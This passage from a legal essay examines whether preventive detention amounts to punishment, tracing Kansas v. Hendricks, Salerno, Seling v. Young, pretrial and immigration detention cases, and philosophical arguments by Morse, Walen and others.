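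The comparison with quarantine shows that confinement without a cure need not be punishment, but the Kansas scheme differed from quarantine in whom it confined and when. Health officials isolate anyone who carries the disease, whether or not she has broken the law, and they do so when they discover it. Kansas confined only people with a criminal charge or conviction, and it usually waited until their sentences were nearly over. A health department would have to justify leaving a prisoner with a known dangerous infection among other inmates for ten years and isolating him only on the day of his release.

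The passage might instead mean that Hendricks was treatable but that treatment was not the state's main concern. Thomas held that even then the Act would not be punitive, as long as treatment was at least a secondary aim. The Act required the department to provide care and treatment. Thomas was not surprised that Hendricks's programme had been "somewhat meager", since he was the first person committed. Kansas had since told the Court that people in the programme received about 31.5 hours of treatment a week, and trained staff from outside the prison service ran his unit.

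### How the two constitutional claims fell

Thomas's finding that the confinement was not punishment largely defeated Hendricks's other claims. The double jeopardy claim failed because the civil commitment was not a second prosecution and the confinement was not a second punishment. Thomas cited *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), where the Court had seen no reason to distinguish the commitment of a prisoner nearing the end of his sentence from any other civil commitment.

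Hendricks also invoked a test from *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), which compares the elements of two offences to see whether they are the same. Thomas replied that the Kansas Act did not define an offence, so there was nothing to compare.

The ex post facto claim also failed because the confinement was not punishment. Thomas added that the Act was not retroactive, because the jury had to find that Hendricks was currently abnormal and dangerous, and his old crimes were only evidence of that. The Kansas Supreme Court later rejected the same two claims from another detainee in *In re Care & Treatment of Hay*, holding that the Act was civil.

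Thomas's second answer depends on the first. A law that added ten years to the sentence of every former burglar who still seemed dangerous would also require a finding of present dangerousness, but it would be an ex post facto law if the ten years were punishment.

### Justice Kennedy's warning

Justice Kennedy, who cast the fifth vote, joined the majority opinion in full but wrote a short concurrence about the dangers of using civil confinement alongside the criminal process. He said that if the Kansas legislature had included treatment only as a sham or pretext, that would have indicated a purpose to punish, but he concluded that Hendricks had not shown this.

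Kennedy's wider concern was that the Act might in practice confine people for life, because professionals who treat paedophilia might never feel able to promise that a detainee was safe. One member of the task force behind the Act had told legislators that it might mean a life sentence, and added "SO BE IT". Kennedy did not think a life sentence would have been too harsh for Hendricks, but he wanted the criminal system to make that decision. He warned against using civil commitment to make up for an "improvident plea bargain".

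This was fairly close to what happened. Prosecutors accepted the minimum sentence in 1984, and ten years later the state found another way to keep Hendricks confined. The prosecutors could not have planned this, because the Act did not yet exist. The risk is greater in later cases, where a prosecutor can offer a short sentence knowing that commitment may follow.

Kennedy ended by saying that earlier decisions would not support civil confinement if it became "a mechanism for retribution or general deterrence", or if mental abnormality proved too imprecise a category to justify it. He did not say how a detainee could prove either condition. A state can avoid mentioning retribution, and a detainee cannot show why people remain confined from their number alone.

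His prediction about duration has held up well. By December 2014 Kansas had committed 287 people, according to state audit figures that Koehle cites. Only three had completed treatment and been discharged, while 28 had died in the programme, 13 had left for technical legal reasons, and 243 remained. Larned State Hospital's *Narrative Information* (2025), a budget request from the hospital that runs the programme, describes its residents as ageing and increasingly resistant to treatment. These figures do not prove that Kansas is punishing anyone, since many residents may still be dangerous, but they make lifelong confinement hard to dismiss as a remote possibility.

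### Justice Breyer's dissent

Breyer listed the Act's resemblances to criminal law: secure confinement, incapacitation, the requirement of a past crime, and the use of prosecutors and a jury. He did not think these alone made the Act punitive, because ordinary civil commitment also confines and incapacitates people, and extra procedures may prevent mistakes. He did not think the word "civil" settled the question either, so he looked for features that would distinguish a state trying to help a patient from one trying to extend a sentence. He considered treatment the most useful of these.

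A legislature that confines someone because of a dangerous abnormality would normally want to cure it if it could. Kansas told the justices that paedophilia was treatable, but when it committed Hendricks, it had not funded a treatment programme or signed a contract with a provider, and it had almost no qualified staff. Breyer gave weight to the Kansas court's finding that treatment was incidental because judges usually know the purposes of their own state's laws better than outsiders do.

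He also objected that the Act put off diagnosis and evaluation until a few weeks before a prisoner's expected release. This made sense if Kansas wanted only to confine Hendricks, since prison already did that, but a ten-year delay was hard to explain if the state wanted to treat him, especially as legislators had declared prison a poor place for rehabilitation.

Breyer argued that Kansas did not need to finish punishing offenders before treating them, because most of the treatment it offered was group therapy and "ward milieu", the supervised routine of life on the ward, and prisoners could receive both while serving their sentences. A Vermont statute had even put treatment before punishment. Hendricks's own history partly weakens this argument. He had refused one prison programme, abandoned another after his parole, and told a state doctor that treatment was worthless. Earlier treatment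 might have failed with him, but that does not explain why the Kansas law delayed treatment for everyone.

Breyer next objected that Kansas did not require anyone to consider milder alternatives, such as a halfway house or supervision after release. *Bell v. Wolfish* had treated the failure to use less harsh methods as a possible sign of an intention to punish. Unlike a state that wanted only to lock an offender up, one that wanted to protect the public and help him would have reason to look for alternatives, so that it did not restrict his liberty more than safety required.

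Breyer compared the laws of 17 states, including Kansas, on dangerous sex offenders to show that a civil scheme could work differently. The table in his appendix shows nine that did not delay treatment until the end of a sentence, although his text says ten. Seven besides Kansas did delay it, two of them only sometimes. Six of those seven required consideration of less restrictive alternatives. The seventh, Iowa, did not, but its law applied only to people convicted after it took effect. Only Kansas combined delayed treatment, no required consideration of less restrictive alternatives, and application to people convicted before its law took effect.

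This is good evidence that Kansas could have protected the public less severely. It is weaker evidence of motive, since legislators responding quickly to a murder may simply have written a poor treatment law. But Breyer did not need to prove a vindictive motive, because he argued that the scheme's features did not fit the civil purpose Kansas gave for it.

Finally, Breyer applied the *Mendoza-Martinez* factors in a single sentence and found that they supported him. His claim that the Act followed "a finding of scienter" is doubtful, because a person acquitted as insane could also be committed. He seems to have been thinking of Hendricks's earlier convictions. He added that he was not claiming every factor indicated punishment, and he based his conclusion mainly on the failure to provide treatment.

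Breyer would only have barred Kansas from adding confinement under the Act to Hendricks's punishment for crimes committed before 1994. The state could still have applied the Act to future crimes, sought longer sentences, or confined people it found to be untreatable.

### Facts and tests

Thomas thought the Kansas court's opinion could mean that Hendricks was untreatable. Breyer answered, correctly, that the court had found him untreated. The Kansas judges also quoted, with approval, a federal decision that criticised Washington State for delaying treatment until after punishment. Delay would hardly matter if treatment were impossible, and Kansas had never argued that Hendricks could not be treated.

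The justices also disagreed about whether Hendricks was receiving treatment. The majority cited a Kansas trial judge's finding, from a hearing in August 1995, that people in the programme were being treated. Breyer objected that the hearing was outside the record and that the state's highest court had refused to take notice of it. He also showed that the evidence from the hearing was mixed. Befort, who directed the programme, had testified there that detainees were getting "essentially no treatment" and that Hendricks had "wasted ten months". The state's attorney general gave the figure of 31.5 hours of treatment a week at oral argument, but she did not say that it applied to Hendricks.

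The justices also disagreed about the conditions of confinement. Thomas relied on the state's assurance that Hendricks would live like other patients. Breyer cited a state official's testimony that the unit was in the psychiatric wing of a prison hospital, where committed people and ordinary prisoners were treated alike.

Breyer's factual arguments are stronger, but the majority could probably have accepted them and still ruled against him. Thomas wrote that the Act would be civil even if treatment was not the state's main purpose, because incapacitating a dangerous and mentally abnormal person was a sufficient civil aim. Breyer thought incapacitation became suspicious when a state could treat someone, said so, and then failed to do it. They disagreed about the test for whether confinement is civil, and more evidence about staffing at Larned would not resolve that disagreement.

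Kennedy had said that sham treatment would suggest a purpose to punish, so a stronger record of neglect could perhaps have changed his vote and the result. Breyer's focus on how Kansas had treated one man looked less promising later that year, when *Hudson* required courts to judge a statute on its face. In 2001, *Seling v. Young* barred most challenges based on how a statute was applied to one person.

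### Hendricks and Salerno compared

The majority in *Hendricks* cited *Salerno* repeatedly, but the laws in the two cases confined different people for different lengths of time.

| | *Salerno* | *Hendricks* |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A pending federal charge | A charge or conviction for a sexually violent offence, usually near the end of a prison term |
| Proof required | Clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would keep others safe | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt that an abnormality or disorder makes sexual violence likely |
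| Duration | Until the criminal case ends | Until the person is safe to release, with a yearly review |
| Condition of the person | No mental disorder required | Difficulty controlling dangerous behaviour |
| Factors the majority used | Nonpunitive purpose and excessiveness | Restraint, history, scienter, the aims of punishment, the link to crime and nonpunitive purpose |

Both laws depend on contact with the criminal courts, but at different stages. Salerno was awaiting trial, and an acquittal would have ended his detention on that charge. Hendricks had already admitted his crimes and served his sentence. Kansas had no pending case to protect, so it needed another reason to single him out, and the majority accepted his mental condition as that reason.

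That condition had to justify much more than anything in *Salerno* did. In *Foucha* the justices had stressed that pretrial detention under the Bail Reform Act was "strictly limited in duration". Breyer made the same point in his *Hendricks* dissent, adding that a due process decision about brief detention could not settle whether Kansas had imposed an ex post facto punishment. Thomas cited *Salerno* only for the propositions that detention is not always punishment and that states may confine mentally ill people who are dangerous, without claiming that the cases were alike.

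The second citation is somewhat circular. Rehnquist had used civil commitment to support pretrial detention, and Thomas then used Rehnquist's list of exceptions to support civil commitment. Each practice has older precedents of its own, but *Salerno*'s mention of commitment adds very little to the argument for extending it to a new group of people.

*Salerno* allows the government to detain a competent adult only while a charge is pending, and *Hendricks* allows indefinite confinement only of someone whose disorder impairs his self-control. Neither decision would let a state keep a mentally healthy, self-controlled mafia boss confined after he had finished his sentence, even if it were certain that he would order another murder.

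The two opinions differ most in method on excessiveness, which was central to the reasoning in *Salerno*. Thomas considered more of the factors than Rehnquist had, but he never separately asked whether total confinement was excessive. He noted that the Act covered only a small and very dangerous group, provided strict safeguards and released people who recovered. Those features limit who is confined and when they are released, but they do not explain why a detainee who could live safely in a supervised halfway house should be in a locked hospital instead. The 1994 Act did not require a judge to consider that question.

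## When detention that is regulatory on paper becomes punitive in practice

Congress defended its law by pointing to the quick trials it promised people like Salerno, and Kansas by pointing to the treatment and yearly reviews it promised people like Hendricks. But in practice a trial may be delayed another year, or a hospital may never hire the therapists. Courts accept, at least in principle, that a detainee can argue under the due process clause that such failures have turned regulation into punishment, but they have mostly rejected the same argument under the bans on double jeopardy and ex post facto laws.

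### How long a defendant can wait for trial

The US Supreme Court upheld the Bail Reform Act in *Salerno* without deciding how long detention under it could last. Rehnquist wrote in the opinion's fourth footnote that the justices took no view on when a particular detention might become "excessively prolonged, and therefore punitive". The word "therefore" suggests that detention becomes punishment once it lasts longer than its regulatory purpose can justify, even if nobody intends to punish the defendant.

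It is hard to tell when regulatory detention becomes punitive, because a dangerous defendant is usually about as dangerous in his thirtieth month in jail as in his first. If judges considered only public safety, they could hold him until trial, however long that took. Appeals courts therefore consider other factors too. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has weighed the length of the detention, the prosecution's responsibility for the delay, the gravity of the charges, and the strength of the evidence that the defendant would flee or endanger people.

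The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied these factors in *United States v. El-Hage* (2000) to a man whom prosecutors described as Osama bin Laden's personal secretary. El-Hage was an American citizen who lived in Texas with his wife and seven children. He had appeared before a grand jury in 1997 as part of the FBI's investigation of al-Qaeda. Federal authorities arrested him in September 1998, the month after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa and killed more than 220 people. He faced six charges of conspiracy to kill Americans and destroy American property abroad, as well as 20 counts of perjury. His trial was due to start in September 2000 and last six to nine months, so he would spend 30 to 33 months in jail without a conviction.

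The judges called the length of El-Hage's detention "extraordinary" and agreed that it weighed heavily in his favour, but they found that the other factors weighed against him. Both sides accepted that the case was exceptionally complex, and nobody had shown that the prosecution was delaying it unnecessarily. The trial judge had suggested an earlier trial on the perjury charges, after which he could reconsider bail, but El-Hage insisted on a single trial. The charges were extremely grave. El-Hage had also travelled widely and apparently had access to false documents, although he had attended both of his grand jury appearances.

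The evidence of danger was less direct. The trial judge found that El-Hage could not resume his active role in al-Qaeda if released. But while he was in jail, prosecutors had given him a great deal of information about their investigation so that he could prepare his defence, and if he passed it on, al-Qaeda might find it easier to avoid investigators. This may well have been true, but it is an uncomfortable reason for a long detention, because the complexity that delayed El-Hage's trial also required prosecutors to disclose more, which made him more dangerous to release.

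The gravity of the charges is an odd factor for deciding whether detention is punishment. Judges set prison sentences partly by the seriousness of the crime, so detention that can last longer because the charge is more serious starts to look like part of the sentence served early. The best defence of this factor is that a serious charge may be evidence of serious danger. Judge Calabresi (2012) took roughly this view in *United States v. Briggs*. He treated the charge as part of the evidence for detention, which left three factors, and added that the evidence must be stronger the longer the detention lasts and the more the prosecution has prolonged it.

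Antonio Briggs owned a clothing store in Buffalo and had no record of violence. He had been in jail for nearly 26 months, charged with a leading role in a drug conspiracy, and still had no trial date. Calabresi upheld the detention but called it "a close call". He allowed Briggs to revive the appeal if the lower court had neither started the trial nor set reasonable bail by 1 February 2013. He also rejected the idea that detention of any length is acceptable if the other factors favour the government.

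The Second Circuit's decisions do not follow the number of months very closely:

| Case | Months already in custody | Further time expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gonzales Claudio* (1986) | 14 | 12 months, including the trial | Detention unconstitutional |
| *Ojeda Rios* (1988) | 32 | 4 months before the trial began | Detention unconstitutional |
| *Millan* (1993) | 24 | 6 to 7 months | Detention upheld |
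| *El-Gabrowny* (1994) | 18 | 9 months | Detention upheld |
| *El-Hage* (2000) | 18 | 12 to 15 months | Detention upheld |
| *Briggs* (2012) | Nearly 26 | No trial date | Upheld, with a deadline |

The *Gonzales Claudio* defendants, accused of taking part in a robbery by Puerto Rican nationalists, successfully challenged their detention after 14 months, while Briggs lost his challenge after almost twice as long. Outcomes in other courts are no easier to predict. In *United States v. Ali*, Judge Huvelle ordered a defendant's release in Washington after more than 28 months because further detention would violate due process. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim from Faulkner, who had been detained for about 18 months. Officers had arrested him as he was about to fly to London with gold bars and his birth certificate. Much of the delay in his case occurred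 because he withdrew a guilty plea after the judge rejected his plea agreement. According to the text on FindLaw, the appeals judges held that this delay did not turn a regulatory purpose into a punitive one.

Who caused the delay is relevant to the government's purpose, although it doesn't change how dangerous the defendant is or how many months he loses. A prosecutor who makes little effort to move a case forward while the defendant sits in jail may be content with the jail time for its own sake. It would also be strange if a defendant could win release by filing motions until his detention had lasted too long. But this factor leaves defendants in large cases vulnerable to long detention, because delays caused by a dozen co-defendants count against the government no more than delays they cause themselves.

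El-Hage's 30 to 33 months in detention may no longer be extraordinary. In the Eastern District of New York, which is within the Second Circuit, detention has recently averaged more than 38 months. Some of that time may come after conviction, but the average suggests that a period the judges accepted for an alleged bin Laden associate is now fairly common for people accused of much less.

A defendant who shows that his pretrial detention has become punitive gets bail or a trial date. The Bail Reform Act stays valid, and other defendants held under it stay in jail. Courts can therefore find one person's detention punitive while still treating the statute as regulatory.

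### Seling v. Young

Andre Brigham Young, who had already been committed as a sexually violent predator, wanted a court to do something similar for him. He had six rape convictions over three decades. In October 1990, the day before he was due to leave prison, Washington State petitioned to commit him under the law that Kansas later copied. A jury unanimously found that he was a sexually violent predator, and the state confined him at its Special Commitment Center.

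The Center stood inside the perimeter of a prison and depended on it for food, medical care and security. Young alleged that for seven years he had lived under harsher restrictions than ordinary state prisoners. He said that staff searched rooms at random, videotaped therapy sessions and withdrew privileges from residents who refused treatment, and that the Center had no certified sex offender therapists. The residents' court-appointed advocate, a psychologist, had come to suspect that the Center was designed to punish people and hold them for life.

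The federal appeals court in San Francisco ordered a hearing on these claims. It reasoned that if Young could prove them, the law would be punitive "as applied" to him, and his confinement would violate the bans on double jeopardy and ex post facto laws. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Seling v Young* by a vote of eight to one.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2001) wrote for the majority that this approach was "unworkable". Unlike a one-time fine, confinement continues for years, and its conditions change. If each detainee could reopen the question whenever conditions got worse, no court could ever settle whether the statute was civil. Washington's highest court had already held that it was civil, and O'Connor thought Young was trying to get around that ruling without challenging it directly. She accepted that some of his allegations were serious.

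Her argument is stronger about remedies than about evidence. If bad conditions turned Young's commitment into a second punishment, the state would have to release him, even if he was still dangerous and it could fix the conditions by hiring therapists. It is also unclear whether the state could commit him again after fixing them. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Souter, wrote in a concurrence that when officials run a civil programme harshly, courts, starting with the state courts, should stop the excess and leave the statute in place.

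But courts can judge a detention even while its conditions are changing. The Second Circuit has ruled on ongoing detentions by deciding what due process permitted at the time and, for Briggs, setting a date on which he could return to court. O'Connor's stronger argument is that the double jeopardy clause requires courts to classify the whole scheme, and a judge cannot sensibly revise that classification every few months.

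Stevens, the only dissenter, argued that Young was offering the conditions of his confinement as evidence that the whole statute was punitive in purpose and effect, not asking for a ruling about his case alone. The "clearest proof" test allows a challenger to show this. Stevens objected that the majority might allow such evidence only in the first challenge to a statute, when the least evidence would be available.

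Hendricks was the first person committed under the Kansas statute, so he could not show how the programme would work in practice. Under *Seling*, a later detainee with ten years of such evidence may be too late to use it. The *Seling* majority did not say whether a court deciding for the first time if a statute is punitive could consider actual conditions. Scalia thought *Hudson* had already ruled this out, and Thomas, concurring separately, would have excluded such evidence at any time. Stevens read the majority as also leaving open a claim that a statute is punitive towards everyone it confines.

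### Conditions and due process

A detainee who loses a double jeopardy claim can still sue over how officials treat her. O'Connor noted that due process still requires the conditions and length of a commitment to bear a reasonable relation to its purpose. Richard Turay, another resident of the Center, had already won such a suit under Section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights. In 1994 a jury found the mental health treatment inadequate, and the judge ordered the Center to hire and train competent therapists and to write a treatment plan for each resident.

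A detainee who sues over excessive force also has less to prove. In *Kingsley v. Hendrickson* (2015), officers at a Wisconsin jail had used a stun gun on a handcuffed man awaiting trial. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that he had to prove only that the force they deliberately used was objectively unreasonable, not that they knew it was excessive or meant to punish him. The majority drew on *Bell v. Wolfish*, which lets a court infer punishment without proof of intent. Scalia dissented, arguing that unreasonable force is not always punishment, since an officer may misjudge a struggle.

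The majority's rule suits people in custody better, though Scalia's objection is reasonable as a matter of language. A detainee can rarely find out what a guard was thinking, and she has no conviction that would entitle anyone to punish her. She also does not need "the clearest proof", because she is not asking a court to override the legislature's labeling of her detention as civil.

Detainees do not win easily even under an objective test. El-Hage also complained about his conditions, which for the first 15 months included solitary confinement. By the time of the appeal he had a cellmate, three family calls a month and a plastic chair for reading documents. The judges accepted that punishment could not justify any of the restrictions, but they thought the need to stop him from communicating with al-Qaeda could. They compared his treatment with that of a convicted prisoner who had ordered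 murders from his cell and lived under tighter rules. A detainee can therefore lose partly because a convict was treated more harshly, even though the detainee is not supposed to be serving a sentence.

### Minnesota's sex offender programme

Minnesota's civil commitment programme for sex offenders provided the fullest test of these due process claims. By 2015 it held more than 700 people and had not fully discharged anyone in over twenty years. In *Karsjens v. Jesson*, a class action by the detainees, Judge Donovan Frank heard evidence for about six weeks and ruled that the programme was unconstitutional on its face and as the state ran it.

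As in Kansas, the lack of discharges proves little by itself. Frank's more important finding was that the state did not regularly reassess whether detainees still met the standard for commitment. He also found that some of them probably did not. Without regular reassessment, people can remain confined after they stop being dangerous, which undermines the best argument in *Hendricks*, that civil confinement differs from a sentence because it lasts only as long as the danger.

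The Eighth Circuit reversed Frank's decision in 2017. He had required the state to show that its law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, as it must when it restricts a fundamental right. The appeals judges required only that the law be rationally connected to a legitimate purpose, and said that the officials' conduct would violate due process only if it shocked the conscience. They thought it was enough that detainees could petition for release themselves. Minnesota had granted its first full discharge in 2016.

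The outcome depended mostly on the choice of standard. Frank's findings about missing assessments are strong evidence that a law restricts liberty more than necessary, but a badly run programme can still have a rational connection to public safety. A right to petition is a weak substitute for regular assessment, because a detainee may have no recent evidence to support the petition.

In 2021 the Eighth Circuit partly revived the case. It held that Frank should judge the claims about punitive conditions by the test in *Bell*, without requiring conduct that shocked the conscience. The detainees still lost, and the appeals court affirmed in 2023, more than eleven years after the litigation began. The case established that people under civil commitment can challenge punitive conditions, but it did not lead to the systematic reassessment Frank had wanted.

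### Immigration detention in 2025 and 2026

Detainees have recently had more success in immigration cases. Courts have treated detention for deportation as civil since *Wong Wing*, and most federal appeals courts now give these detainees the same protection from punishment as people awaiting trial. *Protecting Noncitizens' Liberty* (2026), a Harvard Law Review article, argues that administrations of both parties have increasingly used punitive measures to achieve their policy goals.

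In *Luna Gutierrez v. Noem*, Judge Sooknanan (2025) considered the government's decision to send immigrants from the United States to the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The government held about 500 people there between February and June 2025, at a reported cost of $100,000 per person per day, compared with an average of $165 in a domestic facility. The detainees alleged that guards tied people to restraint chairs for hours when they complained, and that those held in a former military prison had one hour of recreation a day, in an indoor cage.

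Officials' own statements strengthened the detainees' argument. The Secretary of Defense said that Guantánamo "represents deterrence", and President Trump called it "a tough place to get out". Sooknanan considered these remarks strong direct evidence of an intent to retaliate against the detainees and deter others. Under *Bell*, neither retribution nor deterrence is a legitimate reason for detaining people who have not been convicted.

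This seems to conflict with *Hudson*, where the majority held that a deterrent purpose does not make a sanction criminal. Sooknanan answered that *Hudson* concerned double jeopardy, which requires courts to separate civil penalties from criminal ones. Due process forbids the government to use detention as either kind of penalty against someone who has not been convicted. Her distinction is convincing, and it loosens Rehnquist's all-or-nothing approach in *Ward*, because a detention can be civil under double jeopardy and still be punishment that due process forbids.

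The Guantánamo policy allegedly imposed much harsher treatment than ordinary immigration detention, and Sooknanan saw no security reason for sending low-risk people there. She compared it to moving every defendant awaiting trial from local jails to a state's maximum-security prison. The prison's rules might be reasonable for that kind of prison, but the transfer could still be punishment. She did not hold that an official's private wish to punish is always enough to make detention punitive. Someone in ordinary immigration custody would struggle to win by showing only that an official was glad to see him suffer.

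Her ruling only denied the government's motion to dismiss, so she had to assume the allegations were true. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Luna Gutierrez v. Noem* page, which has a docket entry from July 2026, lists the case as ongoing, with no relief granted. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Luna Gutierrez v. Noem* (2025), a notice filed in the case, cites another Washington ruling that civil detention may be punitive if its conditions are no more considerate than those in jails and prisons. That comparison would help many immigration detainees, and it is almost the reverse of the one that defeated El-Hage.

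In *Barco Mercado v. Mullin* (S.D.N.Y. 2026), Judge Lewis Kaplan went further, ruling on a full record and issuing a permanent injunction. The case concerned rooms in a Manhattan office building where Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) held people after arrest. The rooms had no beds, showers or windows, and ICE had designed them for stays of up to twelve hours. When arrests rose in 2025, ICE held people there for days or weeks.

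In *Judge rules ICE sought to 'inflict punishment' on immigrants held in NY*, Sundaram and Gonella (2026) report that one man spent nearly three weeks in a room with up to 90 people, and another went 19 days without washing or changing his clothes. Judge Kaplan found that ICE knew or should have known that this treatment was wrong and continued it "to inflict punishment on detainees and induce them to self-deport". The Department of Homeland Security responded that the rooms were for short-term detention and that it was committed to detainees' safety.

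Detention meant to encourage people to leave works only if it is miserable. In that respect it resembles a punishment more than a tax, which can raise money even if nobody minds paying it. The government could still argue that encouraging people to leave is a regulatory aim, since removing them is the point of the immigration process, but that would not change how the detention works. Overcrowding alone would have been weaker evidence of punitive intent, because an agency that arrests more people than it can house may be reckless without meaning to punish them.

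Other judges have reached similar conclusions. Fox News' *Congressman disputes claims of poor conditions at ICE facility for children* describes an injunction in which Judge Rubin called the conditions in ICE's Baltimore holding rooms "unlawfully punitive". She said the dispute was about the government's failure to treat detainees decently, not about whether it had a legitimate interest. A federal judge in the Southern District of West Virginia wrote that stopping drivers without reasonable suspicion, then detaining them in a way indistinguishable from criminal punishment, "collapses the very distinction the law insists upon".

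These rulings mostly concern where and how the government holds people, but the Fifth Circuit has also limited how long the government can hold them without justifying the detention. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in July that a panel had voted two to one to require a bond hearing within 90 days, at which the government must give a reason specific to the detainee for continuing to hold them. The rule is procedural, and the judges did not have to find that anyone was being punished. It sets a fixed deadline, which the Second Circuit has always refused to do for defendants awaiting trial, but the deadline is for a hearing, not for release.

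### The claims that remain

Once a court has held a statute civil, a detainee can no longer win release by proving that her own treatment amounts to a second or retroactive punishment. She can still bring several other claims:

- Her detention has lasted too long. A defendant awaiting trial can ask for bail or a prompt trial on this ground, as Briggs did.
- The reason for holding her has gone. Under *Foucha*, a state must release a committed person who is no longer both mentally ill and dangerous.
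- Her conditions are punitive or her treatment is inadequate. She can ask a federal court for an injunction, and sometimes for damages.
- Officials are breaking the statute itself. Washington's law promises "adequate care and individualized treatment", and residents can ask the state courts to enforce it.

Detainees may also still be able to claim that the programme punishes everyone in it, if Stevens read *Seling* correctly. That claim would be hard to win, because they would need the clearest proof and would probably have to persuade a court to reconsider an earlier ruling.

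Claims about conditions are the easiest to bring, but they usually lead to better conditions rather than release, and even those improvements can take years. By 2001, residents of Washington's Special Commitment Center had been seeking improvements for almost seven years, with little practical effect according to Justice Stevens. Young had by then spent longer there than he had served on his last sentence. In Manhattan, ICE exceeded the capacity limits in Judge Kaplan's earlier orders on at least 84 days. His permanent injunction requires at least 50 square feet per person, which ICE can provide by moving detainees to another facility.

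## Whether detaining responsible people for predicted harm is punishment by another name

Some philosophers and lawyers object to preventive detention even when the building is comfortable, therapy is available, and the hearing is careful. They think the state wrongs a sane adult whenever it confines her for what she may do. Some also think that such confinement is punishment, whatever the statute calls it.

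Suppose a woman's diary records, over two years, a growing resolve to kill several former colleagues, and her sister takes it to the police. The woman is sane and self-controlled. She has never faced a criminal charge, and she has not threatened anyone, bought a weapon or taken any other step that the criminal law forbids. Suppose also that four out of five people with her history and such a diary kill someone within a year unless the state stops them. Courts have no tool nearly that accurate, but the assumption sets aside the objection that the prediction is probably wrong. *Salerno* would not allow her detention, because she faces no charge, and neither would *Hendricks*, because she has no disorder that impairs her self-control.

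### The argument from responsibility

Stephen Morse, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent much of his career on cases like hers. The argument that Morse (1999), in *Neither Desert nor Disease*, sets out has three steps:

1. A responsible adult can understand the law and choose to obey it.
2. Respect for that ability forbids the state to confine her before she has chosen otherwise.
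3. The state may therefore confine a person only if she deserves it for a past wrong, or if she is not responsible for the danger she poses.

Prison depends on desert, and commitment to a psychiatric hospital depends on a lack of responsibility. Morse (2011), in *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, calls the resulting body of law "desert/disease jurisprudence". Neither ground covers the diarist or other dangerous but responsible people who have committed no crime or have finished their sentences. Morse (2002), in *Uncontrollable Urges and Irrational People*, writes that such people must stay at liberty.

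The state can still threaten the diarist with punishment. *The Preventive State*, a Law & Liberty review of a book by the law professor Michael Corrado, quotes his principle that the state may use force against crime by responsible people only through punishment and the threat of it, "regardless of how dangerous they may be". A threat gives the diarist a reason not to kill but leaves the decision to her, whereas detention takes the decision away, which is why Morse complains that detention treats a person like a wild beast.

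The first step is consistent with the prediction about the diarist, because one in five people like her chooses differently from the rest, and the other four may have been able to. The second step is more doubtful, because governments routinely restrict responsible people before they have done anything wrong. Airport guards, for example, take knives from passengers who have no intention of stabbing anyone. Detention takes away far more liberty than such restrictions do, but the difference is one of degree, and a government can weigh the lost liberty against other people's safety.

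Sandra Mayson, another law professor, draws roughly this conclusion. Mayson's *A Consequentialist Framework for Prevention* (2022) defends preventive coercion solely by its results, without requiring that the person be culpable or ill. It also suggests that this approach might protect liberty and equality better than the present rules. Even Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Salerno*, thought the state might detain someone who was virtually certain to commit an imminent mass killing. If he was right, the second step is a strong presumption and not an absolute rule, and the diarist's case depends on how strong that presumption is.

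Morse rejects consequentialist detention as politically and practically unacceptable, though he does not think it is incoherent. He accepts that strict limits will make the public less safe, and in the diarist's case somebody would probably die as a result. His position doesn't depend on a belief that American law has kept to those limits. Morse (2004), in *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders*, set out the case for purely preventive confinement, found the practice more common than people usually assume, and predicted that courts would keep allowing it.

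Klein and Wittes (2011), in *Preventive Detention in American Theory and Practice*, dispute the "article of faith" that preventive detention is contrary to American values and law, pointing out that many statutes authorize it. Wartime detention of enemy aliens, for example, requires neither a crime nor an illness. These laws are good evidence of American practice, but a principle can be sound even if a government often departs from it.

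### Wrongful detention and disguised punishment

If the argument from responsibility succeeds, it shows that detaining the diarist would be wrong, but not that it would be punishment. On Hart's definition, detaining her would not be punishment, because the state would not be holding her for an offence. Corrado makes the related point that the ban on punishing innocent people cannot by itself show that preventive detention is wrong. He thinks the obstacle is the person's freedom, and that explaining how takes a more complicated argument.

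Morse calls the commitment of sex offenders "blatantly punishment by other means" even though the Supreme Court approved it. Leroy Hendricks's case shows why someone might think so. Kansas held him responsible for his crimes in 1984 and imprisoned him, then argued ten years later that he could not control the same behaviour. The state seems to have stopped treating him as responsible once that could no longer justify holding him.

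A defender of the Kansas law can answer that self-control comes in degrees. A man may find it very hard to resist an urge and still deserve some blame for giving in to it. This removes the contradiction, but the state must then defend the awkward claim that the same impairment is too mild to excuse a crime but serious enough to justify confinement for life. Detaining the diarist would be more honest in one respect, because the state has never blamed her for anything. It would also be harder to justify, because the state could point to neither a crime nor an impairment.

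### Losing the presumption of obedience

Alec Walen, a legal philosopher, accepts most of the argument from responsibility but thinks it permits some long detentions. In *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* (2011), he argues that respect for responsible adults requires the state to presume they will obey the law. It must let them move about freely and hold them to account if they commit a crime. But someone who commits a very serious crime, or a string of serious ones, can lose that presumption for a time as part of the punishment.

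For example, a court might sentence a murderer to twenty years in prison and to thirty years without the presumption. During the ten years after his prison term, the state could detain him if he was still dangerous. He would remain a responsible person, and the state could still punish him for any new crime.

This account fills part of Morse's gap without classifying the murderer as ill. It would probably not have helped Kansas, which passed its statute ten years after Hendricks pleaded guilty. If losing the presumption is part of a punishment, the ban on ex post facto laws should apply to it. The account also has an uncomfortable result when two equally guilty murderers lose the presumption for the same period. One goes home after twenty years, and the other spends ten more in custody because a psychologist thinks he is dangerous. Walen can say that both received the same punishment, but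 the second man may not accept that.

Walen's view is that because the diarist has no convictions, the state must presume that she will obey the law, whatever the evidence suggests. He allows short-term detention to be justified by its consequences, and elsewhere treats anything under six months as short. That might be long enough for her anger to pass or for her colleagues to move away. If not, the state would have to release her even though the evidence that justified holding her had not changed.

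### The argument from quarantine

Quarantine confines people who are sane, responsible and blameless, and hardly anyone thinks it is always wrong. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman used it to argue that a state may sometimes detain dangerous people too. His *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1981) considers arguments on both sides of civil preventive detention and identifies conditions under which it might be legitimate.

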